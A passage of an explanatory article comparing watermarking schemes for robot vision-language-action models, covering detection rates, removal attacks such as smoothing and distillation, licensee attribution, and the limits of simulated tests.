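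The groups of 16 were drawn repeatedly from the same recorded rollouts, so the 100 per cent result doesn't mean the method succeeded in thousands of separate audits. On unmarked LingBot-VA runs in RoboTwin, the actual false positive rate was 2.4 per cent.

The standard attacks alter the commands on their way to the robot, for example by limiting, smoothing or randomly disturbing them. The 84 per cent is an average, and smoothing alone reduced detection to 69 per cent in that setting. With 64 rollouts, the owner could again detect the mark every time.

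More rollouts didn't help against the strongest smoothing and jitter on π0.5 in LIBERO-10. Even with 64 rollouts, detection was 9 per cent after smoothing and 17 per cent after jitter, while the robot still completed about 95 per cent of its tasks. Simple smoothing therefore made Liu and colleagues' own mark hard to detect, as a filter had done with the sine wave described earlier.

In another test, an attacker fine-tuned the weights to evade the verifier, and the mark remained detectable unless the robot stopped being useful. But this attacker left the owner's seed generator in place. A thief with the model file could delete the generator, so the owner has to deliver a sealed package, as with CoNoCo.

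### Which licensee had the copy?

An owner who gives each licensee a different key can score the same recordings against every key. Liu and colleagues tested this with 33 candidate keys. With 16 rollouts, the right key always ranked first. With a single π0.5 rollout, it ranked first 44 per cent of the time in LIBERO-10 and 23 per cent in RoboTwin, compared with 3 per cent by chance.

Only one of the 33 keys was in a robot, and the other 32 were the wrong keys used for calibration. The test still supports more licensees because the right key scores far above the wrong ones. For π0.5 in LIBERO-10, the right key averaged 38.6 over 16 rollouts, while one wrong key in 1,000 reached 11.8. At that threshold, an owner with 1,000 licensees should expect about one false match per audit. If the scores follow a normal distribution, raising the threshold to 18.3 should reduce this to one false match per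 1,000 audits, and the right key would still pass easily.

GuardVLA is much less suitable for this. Its six-bit message has only 64 possible values, and every licensee would need a separately trained model. At the reported 227 GPU hours per marked model, training models for 33 licensees would take about 7,500 GPU hours, not counting any comparison models. Sun and colleagues measured the 227 hours for 35,000 training steps, and their recipe for OpenVLA-OFT has 150,000.

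### Training a new model on the outputs

In distillation, a thief trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of the original, the teacher. Liu and colleagues trained students on demonstrations whose actions came from marked models. The mark disappeared, with AUCs of 0.504 and 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. A student learns what the teacher tends to do in a given situation, but the marked seeds push the teacher's actions in a different random direction each time, so there is no regular pattern to copy.

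They then tried a mark that repeats. The software chose one of 20, 80 or 160 fixed shifts to the seed based on the robot's current state, so the same state always produced the same shift. Students did inherit this mark, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.87. But the seeds no longer looked like ordinary noise, and the small number of shifts leaves far fewer possible keys.

Sun and colleagues report 100 per cent confidence after distillation, but their student started as an exact copy of the marked model and trained for only 400 steps, which is closer to light fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that GuardVLA's mark would transfer to a student that started without it.

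The cost of collecting data matters less to a thief who already has a public base model and a set of demonstrations, though Amir and colleagues expect that cost to deter imitators. Liu and colleagues trained their π0.5 student for 1,500 steps.

| | GuardVLA | Keyed latent method |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect | Replace its projector and action head | Record commands, images and episode numbers |
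| Extra training | Two comparison models, about 456 GPU hours | None |
| Several licensees | A marked model for each | A key for each |
| Stolen weights in new software | Mark remains | Mark disappears |
| Fine-tuning | Survived two tests | Survived four tests, with the generator in place |
| Distillation from a fresh start | Not tested | Mark disappears |

GuardVLA suits an owner who releases the model's weights and can expect a court to order an inspection. The keyed latent method suits an owner who sells a sealed or hosted service, but it requires a model that starts from random noise. It can't mark OpenVLA-OFT, for example, because that model learns to output its commands directly and has no starting noise.

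Newer designs may remove the seed from other models too. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's recent actions instead of noise. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) keeps the noise but chooses it with a trained sampler, because some seeds lead to much better actions than others. A customer who installed such a sampler to improve the robot would unintentionally erase the owner's mark.

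### Simulated arms and physical robots

All these results come from simulation, and LIBERO is an easy test. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes success rates above 90 per cent largely to memorised demonstrations. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), two models with such scores failed every task when the objects were moved slightly, and π0.5 scored 38 per cent on one suite. In another benchmark, changing the camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95 per cent to under 30 per cent.

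A marked model that repeats memorised movements could score as well as an unmarked one and still perform worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. To test for this, researchers would need to run both models on altered scenes, and neither group reports doing so.

Physical robots also add irregular delays. In simulation, delaying π0.5's commands by one step cut detection of the keyed mark from 100 to 28 per cent until the verifier corrected for the delay. The correction assumes a constant delay, but a busy controller or a wireless link may cause the delay to vary.

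*Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (Chang, Amir and colleagues, 2026) extends CoNoCo to send keyed messages through robot motion. In a test on real hardware, a motion-capture system read eight bits from the movements of four wheeled robots in 10 seconds. The robots ran ordinary controllers with added noise, which are simpler than VLA models.

### Retraining by an intruder

Both marks survive fine-tuning, so neither can show an operator that a model has been fine-tuned. GuardVLA's confidence would probably stay near 100 per cent even if an intruder fine-tuned the model to swing the robot's arm towards people.

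Sun and colleagues' own proof supports this. If the detector separates marked from unmarked models by a margin Δ, and its score changes by at most *L* per unit of change in the weights, the mark survives any change smaller than Δ/(2*L*), malicious or not. They don't report Δ or *L*, so an operator can't work out how large a malicious change could be while leaving the mark intact.

An operator also can't tell from a change in the keyed mark's strength whether the model's weights have changed. After fine-tuning, the single-rollout AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.83 for LingBot-VA in RoboTwin but rose from 0.90 to 1.00 for π0.5 in LIBERO-10.

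The key could help with a different check, in which a second computer runs the approved model and compares its commands with the robot's. If the model starts from random noise, the second computer also needs the robot's seed. With β at 1, anyone who holds the key knows the exact seed of every marked chunk. But an operator who controls the robot's software could log every seed without a watermark, including those of unmarked chunks.
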